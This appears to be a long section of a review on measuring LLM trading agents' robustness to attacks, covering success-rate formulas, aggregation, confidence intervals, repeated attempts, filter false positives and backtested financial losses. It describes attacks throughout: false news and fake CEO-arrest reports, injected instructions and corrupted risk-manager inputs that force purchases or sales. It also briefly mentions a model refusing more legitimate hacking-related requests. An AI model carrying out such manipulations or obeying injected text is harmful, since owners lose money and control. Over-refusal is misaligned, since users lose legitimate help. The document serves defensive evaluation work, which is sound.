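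None of these rules measures the net effect on the number of sales. If the ten other changes were all cancelled sales, the agent would sell 30 times under attack instead of 20, an increase of only ten. Na and colleagues also calculated this net change, and in some cases it was negative. In one, they altered the market analyst's instructions to try to make a team of Qwen agents buy. The team revised its reports before deciding. The attack succeeded in 40.4% of the decisions the formula counts, but the team bought less often overall than in the clean run. The formula leaves out the 251 of 299 cases in which the team had planned to buy, and the attack cancelled more of those purchases than it created elsewhere.

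The Qwen teams bought so often in the clean run that only 45 to 106 decisions remained for testing forced purchases, compared with 209 to 294 for the GPT-4.1 teams. The two samples also differ because the Qwen decisions came from days when even a team inclined to buy had chosen not to. Na and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two models' success rates directly.

Testers can also leave out runs where the agent failed at its ordinary work. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, reports one attack success rate for all cases and another for cases where the agent completed its original task. The second rate helps find attacks that an owner wouldn't notice. In a trading test, however, it could leave out an attack that stopped the agent from placing any valid order, which can be costly if the agent needs to sell.

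Some percentages count designs rather than decisions. In their September review, Wang and Saxena found that 12 of 15 published designs, or 80%, received no credit on at least one of four measures: foreseeing a crash, reacting to it, limiting losses and recovering. This doesn't mean that 80% of attacks on those designs would succeed, or that the other three designs are safe.

### Counting the false items an agent reads

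An attack through the news can fail because the agent ignored the false report or because it never retrieved it. Liu and colleagues therefore report two percentages:

exposure rate = (false items retrieved) / (all items retrieved)

ASR = (decisions that differ from the clean run) / (all decisions)

The AutoRedTrader program had an exposure rate of 69% and changed 16 of 60 decisions, a success rate of 26.67%. LIFE, an older method for generating fake news, had a higher exposure rate of 73% but changed nine decisions. Another, Pliny, had an exposure rate of 35% and changed ten. Exposing the agent to more false items evidently wasn't enough to change more decisions.

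The 69% exposure rate counts news items and the 26.67% success rate counts days, so dividing the second by the first, which gives 39%, does not show how often the attack worked when the agent read something false. The published exposure rates all fit a total of 300 retrieved items, or five a day. If 69% of the items were false and they were spread at random, the chance that all five on a given day were genuine would be 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%. The agent probably read something false on almost every day, so the attack's success rate on those days would still be about 27%.

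### Combining several attacks

A robustness percentage usually covers a list of attacks, and testers can combine the results in several ways. Suppose they run five attacks separately on the same 100 decisions, and the attacks change 0, 5, 5, 10 and 30 of them.

| Method | Calculation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 − (0 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 30)/5 | 90% |
| Worst attack | 100 − 30 | 70% |
| Resists all five | 100 − decisions changed by at least one attack | 50% to 70% |

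The last result is a range because the five totals don't show which decisions each attack changed. If the largest attack changed every decision that the others changed, 30 decisions are vulnerable and 70 withstand every attack. If no two attacks changed the same decision, 50 are vulnerable. Testers can calculate the exact figure if they keep the result for each decision.

The mean is the easiest of the three scores to inflate. Adding five more attacks that change nothing would raise it from 90% to 95%, although the agent would be no safer. The other two would stay the same. The mean is useful for estimating the average damage if real attackers use each listed attack about equally often, but an attacker who knows which one works best has no reason to do that.

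Image-recognition researchers have measured how often different attacks succeed on the same images. The best model in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) classified 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0% of images correctly under three types of attack. These scores average 55.1%, but the model classified only 47.0% of images correctly under all three. That is one percentage point below the lowest single score, so the most effective attack alone accounted for nearly all the images that the model misclassified under any attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), an image-recognition benchmark, reports average and worst-case scores separately.

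Attacks on trading agents may overlap less, because their success depends on what the agent planned to do. In Wang and Saxena's main test, fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. A specific false event changed 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase. Ten of the 15 stocks were planned holds and five were planned purchases, so an attacker who always used a false event would succeed 79% of the time, which gives a robustness of 21%. If the attacker instead guessed the plan correctly and chose the better technique for each stock, the success rate would rise to 94% and robustness would fall to 6%.

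The worst-case score also depends on what testers treat as one attack. The 21% score is an average over five different false events. Two of them worked every time, so the worst-case score would be zero if testers treated each false item as a separate attack. Mean robustness across all 25 false items is 38%.

A worst-case score can also be too extreme to be informative. In the other test, each of the 22 events changed the decision every time on at least one of the 15 stocks, so every event has a worst-case robustness of zero. Wang and Saxena point out that this was almost guaranteed, since the decision changed every time for nearly half of all event-stock pairs. The average over all 15 stocks is more useful for comparing the events.

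An agent that resists each attack on the list may still fail when an attacker combines two. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports this problem in image recognition, for combinations such as a slight rotation and small changes to the pixels. Similarly, a trading test that falsifies prices in one run and news in another does not show how the agent responds when the false prices and false news agree.

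### Averaging over unequal groups

Results for different stocks need combining too. Na and colleagues tried to reverse the trader's decisions, so their attack could force a purchase only where the trader would have decided to sell without it. Some assets had few such decisions.

| Asset | Decisions counted | Changed to a purchase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 6 | 2 | 33.3% |
| Microsoft | 3 | 3 | 100% |
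| Nvidia | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Tesla | 45 | 2 | 4.4% |
| Bitcoin | 22 | 4 | 18.2% |
| **All** | **80** | **11** | **13.8%** |

Dividing 11 by 80 gives an attack success rate of 13.8%, for a robustness of 86%. Averaging the five success rates instead gives 31.2%, for a robustness of 69%. The difference comes mainly from Microsoft, whose three decisions count as much in the average as Tesla's 45. Equal weights make sense if the owner trades all five assets equally and each rate is reliable, but three decisions are far too few for a reliable rate. In Wang and Saxena's main test, the two methods give the same answer because every stock had the same number of runs.

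### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again will succeed more often than a single-attempt score suggests. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An agent that resists 95% of attacks has a p of 5%. If someone attacks it once a day for 20 trading days, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so its robustness is 95% when measured per decision but 36% when measured per month.

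In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found published comparisons that mix the two kinds of score. In one, a jailbreaking method with a success rate of 89% appeared far better than another with 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a method that works on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once for 98% of requests.

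Two attack methods swapped rank when Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts each was allowed. A method that repeatedly rewords a request beat one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points when the first was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the second only one. When both were allowed at most five, the rewording method was 50 points behind. The researchers also changed how that method searched for new wordings, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

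The formula can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts, because attempts often aren't independent. For example, two agents might each fail 20% of the time, but one always fails in the same fifth of situations and never in the others, while the other has a 20% chance of failing in any situation. After ten attempts in each situation, an attacker would have succeeded at least once in 20% of situations against the first agent and in 89% against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect when they made a model's answers more random. The success rate of a single attempt mostly stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose.

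Testers can avoid the confusion by publishing both figures. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports two rates for agents that use tools: the ordinary success rate and Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts worked.

### Why 62% and 26.67% can't be ranked

Wang and Saxena's false news changed 62% of decisions, and AutoRedTrader changed 26.67%. The two studies ran very different tests, but their figures look more comparable than most because both count any change from the clean run and include all decisions.

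| | Wang and Saxena | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What had to change | The action or the number of shares | The action |
| Decisions counted | 3,750 runs on 15 stocks, all for one trading day | 60 days of bitcoin trading |
| False text | One item, shown to the agent every time | Items that the agent might or might not retrieve |
| Other changes by the attacker | None | Changes to the agent's standing instructions |
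| Effect of earlier attacks | None, because each run starts afresh | Can remain in the agent's memory |

The first difference hardly matters, because 95% of the changes Wang and Saxena recorded, including those from injected instructions, involved a different action. The other differences could matter a great deal, and they don't all affect the success rate in the same direction. Showing the false item every time and altering the agent's instructions both make an attack more likely to succeed, but each study did only one of these. The agents and their plans also differed, and success varied widely between stocks even within Wang and Saxena's test.

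The figures therefore don't show whether AutoRedTrader is a weaker attack or Liu and colleagues' agent is more robust. Wang and Saxena nevertheless contrast the 26.67% with the two of their own items that worked on every stock, which suggests that the attacks can be ranked. Ranking them would require running both against the same agent on the same days, with the same access and the same rule for success.

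Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mistake to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. Both percentages can be accurate, and a larger sample wouldn't make them comparable. They argue that a fair comparison needs matching definitions as well as accurate measurement.

### "31% fewer vulnerabilities"

Companies also advertise robustness figures. CleverX, which recruits experts for business clients, claims in *Fortifying trading algorithms with 31% fewer vulnerabilities* to have improved the trading algorithms of an unnamed US investment manager with $38 billion in assets. It says 18 market-risk specialists took part in a 12-week programme of simulated manipulation, extreme market conditions and repairs.

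CleverX doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities before or after. With rounding, a 31% fall could be from 13 to 9 or from 100 to 69. CleverX also doesn't define a vulnerability, which could be a programming error, a missing limit or a market scenario in which the algorithm loses money. An error shared by three algorithms could count once or three times. The specialists scored the weaknesses by risk, but the headline figure apparently counts them all equally, so the ones they removed may have been the least serious.

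The starting point is also unclear. CleverX reports that the specialists found previously unknown weaknesses, which would have raised the count during the programme. If the 31% means that they found 13 weaknesses and the client repaired four, nine known weaknesses remained at the end. The last four weeks included checks of the repairs, but CleverX doesn't say whether these used new scenarios or the ones that had guided the repairs.

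The 31% reduction in weaknesses can't be converted into a robustness percentage either. Suppose all 13 weaknesses let an attacker change the same 30 decisions out of 100. Repairing four of them would leave all 30 decisions exposed, so the agent would still resist every attack in only 70% of cases. But if one of the four had been the only way to change most of those decisions, the same repairs would have made the agent much safer. To tell which case is closer to the truth, the client would need a list of the attacks, a rule for what counts as a successful attack, and the decisions each attack changed before and after the repairs.

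## Test conditions that raise or lower the percentage

An agent's score also depends on the test setup. A different feed layout or trading day can change the score by tens of percentage points, even when the model, false text and success formula stay the same.

### Labelled and unlabelled attacks

In most of their October study, Wang and Saxena placed the false item at the end of the agent's news, under a marker labeling it adversarial. A real attacker wouldn't add that marker, so they also ran a version in which the item came first and looked like an ordinary headline. In each version, they tested 12 false items on each of three stocks three times, for a total of 108 decisions per model.

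| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a robustness of 100% in the labelled version of the test and 54% without the label. Without the label, it still did best of the four models, but its lead over GPT-4o-mini shrank from 34 points to 14. The labelled test seems to measure mainly whether a model acts on a warning that it would never receive in real use.

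The label may not explain the whole difference, because the item's position also changed. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have to test a labelled item at the top and an unlabelled one at the end.

The 62% success rate in the main test and the 45% for GPT-5 both come from labelled attacks, so Wang and Saxena treat their main figures as lower bounds. That is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, but the label made no difference to GPT-4.1-mini, so it is hard to guess how GPT-5 would do without the label.

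### What the agent was about to do

The fake panel of technical indicators worked far better on planned holds (91%) than on planned purchases (12%). Wang and Saxena argue that real indicators already supported the purchases, so a fake panel couldn't override them. But the one panel they print recommends buying. Part of the apparent resistance may be agreement with the attack, since an agent that is about to buy can follow that advice without changing its decision.

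The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of planned decisions. The last column below shows the result if the agent had planned ten purchases and five holds and the success rate for each kind of plan had stayed the same.

| Attack | Ten holds, five purchases (actual) | Five holds, ten purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Fake indicator panel | 65% | 38% |
| Specific false event | 79% | 90% |

Robustness against the fake panel would rise from 35% to 62% with no improvement in the agent. The agent's plans do change between test days. It planned to hold Tesla and Amazon in the main test but to buy both on the day Wang and Saxena used to compare cautious and aggressive settings.

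Whether the agent already owns shares also affects the percentage. In one test, the agent was already about to sell any shares it owned, so the attacks did not change its decision. The test gave equal weight to holding no shares, shares showing a profit and shares showing a loss. Averaging over all three would give an attack success rate of 19% and a robustness of 81%, compared with a robustness of 42% when the agent held no shares. A fairer test would use false reports that give the agent a reason to keep its shares.

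### Which stocks the testers choose

The average success rate would have been 84% if the test had used only the three most vulnerable stocks, and 38% if it had used only the three most resistant.

The agent's plans explain part of this range, since attacks succeeded 68% of the time on planned holds and 48% on planned purchases. But Microsoft (34%) and Amazon (87%), the stocks with the lowest and highest rates, were both planned holds. The agent had only one plan per stock that day, so the test can't separate the effect of the plan from the effects of the company's industry, its size or the model's knowledge of it.

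Several of Wang and Saxena's smaller tests used Apple, Tesla and Nvidia, sometimes with Amazon and Microsoft. In the main test, the three-stock and five-stock groups both averaged 61%, almost the same as all 15 stocks, so the choice of stocks probably didn't distort the results much.

Which stock is most resistant can also depend on whether the attacker wants to force a purchase or a sale. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Na and colleagues' trading system when a tenth of the news articles were false.

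| Asset | Planned purchases in 61 days | Planned sales in 61 days | Forced purchases | Forced sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 39 | 3 | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| Nvidia | 36 | 4 | 40.0% | 14.0% |
| Apple | 31 | 6 | 10.0% | 25.5% |
| Bitcoin | 16 | 22 | 15.6% | 30.8% |
| Tesla | 0 | 45 | 4.9% | 56.2% |

Tesla was the hardest asset to make the system buy and the easiest to make it sell. The system was already bearish on Tesla, so little manipulation may have been needed to make it sell on days when it otherwise wouldn't have. Some of these rates are based on few decisions, such as 16 for Tesla's forced sales and 22 for Microsoft's forced purchases.

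### Control runs

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. Wang and Saxena recorded the clean decisions at temperature 0 and ran the attacks at 0.1, and this difference alone could have changed some decisions. They therefore did their 150 clean reruns, ten for each stock, at 0.1, and no decision changed.

This result suggests that random changes affect fewer than about 2% of decisions on those stocks. Wang and Saxena slightly overstate the result when they conclude that none of their successes came from chance, but subtracting two points from 62% would make little difference.

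If some decisions also change in clean reruns, testers can subtract that rate from the rate under attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that detects injected instructions, does this for attacks on language models. One attack tells a model to use emoji, which it might do anyway, so the study also ran each model on the same documents without the attack and subtracted the rate at which the behaviour appeared. In a trading test, if 30% of decisions changed under attack and 8% changed in clean reruns, the attack would account for about 22 percentage points.

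Wang and Saxena acknowledge that clean reruns don't show whether any extra text would have had the same effect. They could test this by inserting a harmless item of similar length in the same place. The closest test in their study put a false report about one company in another company's feed. No decision changed in 14 of the 18 company pairs, and three of the four exceptions involved Nvidia's feed. Extra text by itself therefore seems to have little effect on most stocks.

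### What 15 successes out of 15 show

For the two false items that worked on all 15 stocks, Wang and Saxena's 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 100%. Such an interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If L is the lowest such rate, then

L¹⁵ = 0.025

which gives L = 0.78. At any lower rate, 15 successes in a row would happen less than 2.5% of the time.

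A common shortcut estimates the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of observations. When p is 1, this formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply complete certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such methods, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), when a test has fewer than a few hundred observations.

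Testers must also decide what counts as one observation. Each of the two items had 150 runs, and treating them as independent would narrow the interval to between 98% and 100%. But if the agent sells a stock in one run, it will probably sell it again in the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for results that come in groups like this:

SE²(corrected) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

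SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ values. The sum pairs every run with every other run on the same stock. If runs on the same stock tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they always give the same result, each stock counts as a single observation.

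Wang and Saxena publish no confidence interval for their 62% average. Treating the 15 stock averages as the observations gives a margin of about ten points either way, or a range of 52% to 72%. The margin would be about 1.6 points if all 3,750 runs were independent, but for predicting the result on other stocks, they are only about as informative as 100 independent runs. The 52% to 72% range is also rough because it comes from 15 stocks on one trading day.

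The main comparison is much more reliable. False information changed more decisions than injected instructions did on all 15 stocks, and the smallest gap was 28 points. Comparing the two attacks on the same stock removes the effect of differences between stocks, which cause most of the uncertainty in the average.

The 78% limit also does not account for the two items being the best of 25. With enough items, one may do well by luck. A strict correction for 25 comparisons lowers the limit to 63%. But both items again changed every decision when Wang and Saxena reran them with and without the company's name, so luck is an unlikely explanation, at least for these stocks.

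### No successes and repeated attempts

A test with few trials can give a perfect robustness score to an agent that is still vulnerable. If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate a test of this size would find no successes about 5% of the time. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials, so 1,000 trials without a success would lower it to about 0.3%.

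For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no successes in 108 labelled runs, the limit depends on what the tester treats as independent.

| What counts as one observation | Number | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| A run | 108 | 2.7% |
| A false item on one stock | 36 | 8% |
| A stock | 3 | 63% |

The last row is the most relevant to how the model would behave on other stocks, but three stocks are far too few to tell.

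Even a small weakness matters if the attacker can keep trying. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A test of 100 attempts therefore has a 37% chance of missing the weakness. An agent that passes every run can still be more likely than not to fail against an attacker who tries 100 times.

Real attempts are often not independent. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 gives success rates for single and repeated attempts to manipulate an agent through instructions hidden in what it reads while it writes code, uses a computer or browses the web. The tests don't involve trading. The last column shows the rate the formula would predict if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

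| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browsing | 31.5% | 10 | 63% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 33% | 67% |

In the browsing test, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted all ten attempts in 48 of 129 scenarios. In the other 81, about half the attempts succeeded. The average success rate of 31.5% doesn't show this split, so the formula overestimates how many scenarios an attacker could eventually break.

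If a trading agent nearly always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker gains almost nothing by reposting a report that failed, but a report about a different event or stock might work.

### Variation between runs

Na and colleagues set the temperature to 0 throughout, but their results still varied. Each decision in their system takes about ten calls to a language model, so a small difference in one answer can affect the later ones. The program also chose at random which posts or articles to corrupt. Wang and Saxena's 150 unchanged decisions came from an agent that makes a single call, so they provide little evidence about a system like this.

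To measure how much success rates vary between repeats, Na and colleagues repeated 31 combinations of attack, aim and system design three times each on the same 50 days of trading, counting each asset's day separately. The rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repeats, and 90% of pairs of repeats were within 11 points of each other. Each rate came from 27 to 50 decisions, so the average difference is one or two decisions.

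Their largest differences are far bigger than this. For example, corrupting the risk manager was the most successful attack on a single role in every repeat. Some smaller differences could be due to chance. When the share of posts with injected instructions rose from 10% to 40%, forced purchases fell from 24.0% to 19.1%, and at 80% they rose to 26.8%. The full test should vary less than the repeats because it covers 305 days of trading instead of 50, but a five-point difference is still small, so it is not good evidence that 40% is a weaker attack than 10%.

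The repeats all use the same 50 days, so they don't measure how results would vary in another market, and consecutive trading days often resemble each other. Na and colleagues also repeated only the attacked runs, so they can't estimate how often decisions would change without an attack and subtract those changes, as *Confidently Wrong* does.

Testers also need a rule for runs that time out or produce no readable order. If 5% of runs fail, counting them as resisted attacks instead of successful ones raises measured robustness by five percentage points. *PACE* (2026), a study of a defence for agents that use tools, reports technical failures separately and removes a result from its main table when these failures exceed 5%. It also groups related actions when calculating uncertainty, for the same reason that runs on one stock should be grouped.

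### True news that a defence blocks

When a test includes a defence, the attack success rate is incomplete without the false-positive rate, which is the share of true reports that the defence blocks. If an agent receives 1,000 true reports and 10 false ones in a year, a filter that catches 80% of false reports and blocks 5% of true ones would stop 8 false reports and 50 true ones, so most of what it blocked would be news the owner wanted the agent to use.

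Most filters have an adjustable threshold, so testing each at a single setting isn't enough to compare them. For example, filter A might let 20% of attacks succeed and block 15% of true news, while filter B lets 30% succeed and blocks 2%. If B were made strict enough to block 15% as well, it might let only 10% of attacks succeed, which would make it the better filter. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend measuring both rates at many thresholds and comparing defences at the same false-positive rate.

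The two suggested reference points are the undefended agent, which has a 61.7% attack success rate and blocks no true news, and the team with a central aggregator, which has a 9.5% attack success rate and an estimated false-positive rate of about 0%. A text filter that halves the undefended agent's attack success rate while blocking up to 5% of true news would not be an improvement on that team, although it is described as one. Its attack success rate would be about 31%, compared with the team's 9.5%, and it could also block more true news.

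The team's false-positive rate of about 0% is also weak evidence, because only one of its eight clean decisions was a trade. Wang and Saxena's proposed test, too, measures false positives on the clean feeds from their control runs. If those feeds contain few urgent reports, a filter that blocked every genuine report of an arrest could still appear to block nothing. A better sample would include true reports of the kinds of events the attacks invent.

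*Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) tested whether models could recognise news that might move a share price. Models mistook unimportant or old information for important new information on 20.9% of recent articles but only 0.6% of historical documents, so a test made up mostly of historical documents would have produced a much lower error rate. This error is different from blocking true news, but the choice of sample can distort the measurement of either.

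The study also found that accuracy on important events didn't predict the number of false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 differed by only one correct answer, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly treated 24.9% of the unimportant items as significant, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4.

A model that gets better at refusing malicious requests can get worse at accepting legitimate ones. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of hacking-related requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

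### When a score expires

A robustness percentage applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions, tested on data from one period. A newer version can have a very different score. In Anthropic's browsing test, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 review of two later models, reports a further improvement in resistance to injected instructions. But updates don't always help. On the mixed tasks, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The rate for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, was 43.9%, so a score for one version of GPT-5.6 may not apply to another.

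Turning off extended reasoning raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7% to 17% in coding tasks, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in browsing tasks. A tester who tried only one kind of task would be wrong about how the setting affects the other.

Many of the models in the trading studies are no longer the strongest available, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 in Wang and Saxena's study, GPT-4.1 in Na and colleagues', and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Sonnet 5 has replaced. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is better at resisting injected instructions, but that doesn't show whether it is also better at detecting false headlines.

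The older results may still be relevant to owners who use cheap models. Wang and Saxena argue that such models are the realistic choice for retail trading, because the most capable ones cost 10 to 100 times as much per decision and can take too long to react to news. Their argument is reasonable for an agent that trades within seconds of a headline, but less convincing for slower systems such as TradingAgents, which now uses a stronger model by default.

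A test can also become too easy to show whether a new model is more robust than the last. Anthropic stopped reporting one benchmark of injected instructions because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

Rerunning an old trading test on a newer model doesn't always give a fair comparison with the older one. Na and colleagues used prices and news from January to March 2026, after their models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. A newer model's training data may include those months. Its decisions in the test without an attack could then depend on memory, and it might detect false news because the true story was in its training data. Testers would need to run both models on data from after the newer one's training, which is possible only while the older model is still available.

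## Measuring robustness by money gained or lost

An attack success rate measures how often an attack changes an agent's decisions, but not how much money those changes cost the owner. To estimate the cost, testers run a backtest (a replay of trading on historical prices) with and without the attack and compare the two accounts. The estimate depends on which financial measure they use.

### Return, drawdown, Sharpe ratio and concentration

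Suppose an account holds these invented amounts over three days.

| | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | $10,000 | $10,400 | $10,200 | $10,500 |
| Attacked run | $10,000 | $11,000 | $9,350 | $10,500 |

Total return is (final value − starting value)/starting value. It is 5% in both runs, so by this measure the attack did no harm.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a percentage of the peak. It is 1.9% in the clean run and 15% under attack. An owner who had to withdraw the money on day 2 would have lost $650 instead of gaining $200.

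The Sharpe ratio is the average daily return divided by the standard deviation of the daily returns, which measures how widely they vary. It is 0.53 in the clean run and 0.16 under attack. Researchers usually multiply it by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, which gives 8.4 and 2.6. Such high values from three days of trading show how unreliable the ratio is over short periods.

Position concentration, the share of the account in its largest holding, can reveal a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss. For example, Yan and colleagues falsified an agent's account records, which made it keep buying a stock that happened to rise.

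These measures can contradict one another. In one of Sua and colleagues' tests, negative posts about Apple lowered a team's monthly return by 0.3 points but raised its annualised Sharpe ratio by 3.2. Yan and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 1.98 for the agent that lost 61% of its money. The ratio can be positive despite a loss because it uses the simple average of the returns. An account that falls 50% one day and rises 60% the next has an average daily return of +5% but ends up 20% smaller.

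### Changed decisions that cost nothing

Na and colleagues estimated the cost of a single changed decision. They took the clean sequence of decisions for one asset, replaced one day's decision with the one made under attack, and reran a $100,000 backtest. The effect is the difference in final value, and a failed attack counts as zero. The table averages the results for forced purchases and forced sales.

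| What the attacker changed | Success rate | Mean effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debater's instructions | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| The text given to the risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| A tenth of the social media posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| A tenth of the news articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| The trader's instructions | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager changed nearly every decision it could, but a typical successful change lost the account no money. In this backtest, the account is always either fully invested in the asset or fully in cash, so changing "hold" to "buy" has no effect when it is already invested, and changing "hold" to "sell" has no effect when it is in cash.

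The attack on the trader succeeded least often. When it did succeed, it typically lost money, but its average effect was a gain, which Na and colleagues attribute to a few days with large price movements. There were only 33 successes in total, so the average could easily be a loss in another quarter.

All the averages are below 0.1% of the account, but each measures the effect of one day's decision. Someone who controls the risk manager can force a decision every day, so the harm could add up. The method also assumes that the agent's later decisions stay the same. This avoids the chain of altered trades behind Rizvani and colleagues' 17.7-point loss, but it leaves out the agent's real reaction to the changed position.

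### Victims who make a profit

Wang and Saxena tested sustained campaigns in their October study. Their agent traded six stocks for two months, one at a time, with $10,000 of its own money and up to $10,000 in borrowed money. One campaign repeatedly showed the agent a false consensus in favour of buying, and the other repeatedly showed it a false report of the chief executive's arrest. The table gives the difference from the clean run, averaged over three repeats.

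| Stock | Forced buying: profit | Forced buying: drawdown | Forced selling: profit | Forced selling: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |
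| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **+7.9** | **−$309** | **−4.1** |

Forced buying made money for the owner on average, but Micron accounts for much of that average, which falls to $590 without it. The attack also exposed the owner to much larger losses. Each false item led the agent to commit about $16,000, so a 10% fall in the stock would have cost $1,600, or 16% of the owner's money. In a falling market, the same buying campaign would probably have lost money, and forced selling might have saved some. Wang and Saxena conclude that although the attacker controls the agent's decision, the market determines whether it makes or loses money.

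A single false item had little effect, with an average gain of $30 from forced buying and $125 from forced selling.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports the same dependence on the market in agents that were not attacked. Across 91 backtests of six models, exposure to the market and to broad stock styles, such as growth, explained a median of 78% of the return. No run showed statistically significant skill beyond that. An attack that makes an agent hold more shares will therefore tend to raise its return when the market rises.

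This may also explain Na and colleagues' results for sustained attacks, which were meant to force purchases. They ran the full sequence of attacked decisions for each team of analysts and compared the team's return with that of buying and holding the asset.

| How the team decides | Clean lead over buying and keeping | Success rate, false news | Lead lost | Success rate, injected posts | Lead lost |
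|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 12.3 points | 44.2% | 12.0 points | 51.2% | 12.4 points |
| Revision | 6.3 | 14.2% | 3.2 | 28.1% | 6.5 |
| One decision agent | 5.4 | 23.6% | 4.0 | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Chain | 4.6 | 41.6% | 5.0 | 44.8% | 4.3 |

The chain and the vote had similar success rates, but the vote lost more than twice as much. Without an attack, the voting team bought in only 11 of 305 decisions, so its large lead probably came from staying in cash while prices fell. An attack that keeps forcing purchases makes any of these teams buy and hold the asset, so the team with the largest lead can lose the most.

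### One month of false news

In Yan and colleagues' fake-news test, false stories replaced the genuine news and posts about selected stocks, while prices stayed accurate. The adaptive agent again traded $5,000 during October 2025.

| Adaptive agent | No news | Genuine news | False news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Maximum drawdown | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% |
| Sharpe ratio | 5.72 | 4.34 | 3.20 |
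| Average share in largest holding | 26% | 43% | 41% |

The false news lowered the return by 6.33 points, or about $317, but hardly changed the drawdown. Some of the loss came from missing the genuine news that the false stories replaced. An agent with no news would have earned 3.78 points less than one with genuine news, so the false stories lowered the return by roughly another 2.55 points.

The procedural agent returned 5.83% with false news, but Yan and colleagues report no run in which it read genuine news, so the test can't show whether the false news helped or harmed it. They describe the return as close to the clean baseline and conclude that the agent's fixed stages partly protected it. However, the baseline in their chart is the adaptive agent's, and the procedural agent's own clean runs in the other tests returned less than 1%.

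The adaptive agent's loss could also be partly chance. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. Those runs lasted 10 to 12 months, and differences over one month should be smaller. But Yan and colleagues' agent at one point had 80% of its money in one stock, which makes large differences more likely. If the variation were as large as in Wang's backtests, distinguishing a 6.3-point effect from chance would take at least six runs with genuine news and six with false news. Yan and colleagues report one result for each condition, again without fees or slippage.

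### Models that barely trade

*TraderBench*, a benchmark for financial agents, combines several of these measures in one score. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, had 12 models trade cryptocurrencies on historical prices under four conditions. The score for each condition consists of total return (35%), Sharpe ratio (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and a penalty for drawdown (15%). The overall score is then

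0.4 · unaltered + 0.3 · noisy + 0.1 · mixed + 0.2 · false signals

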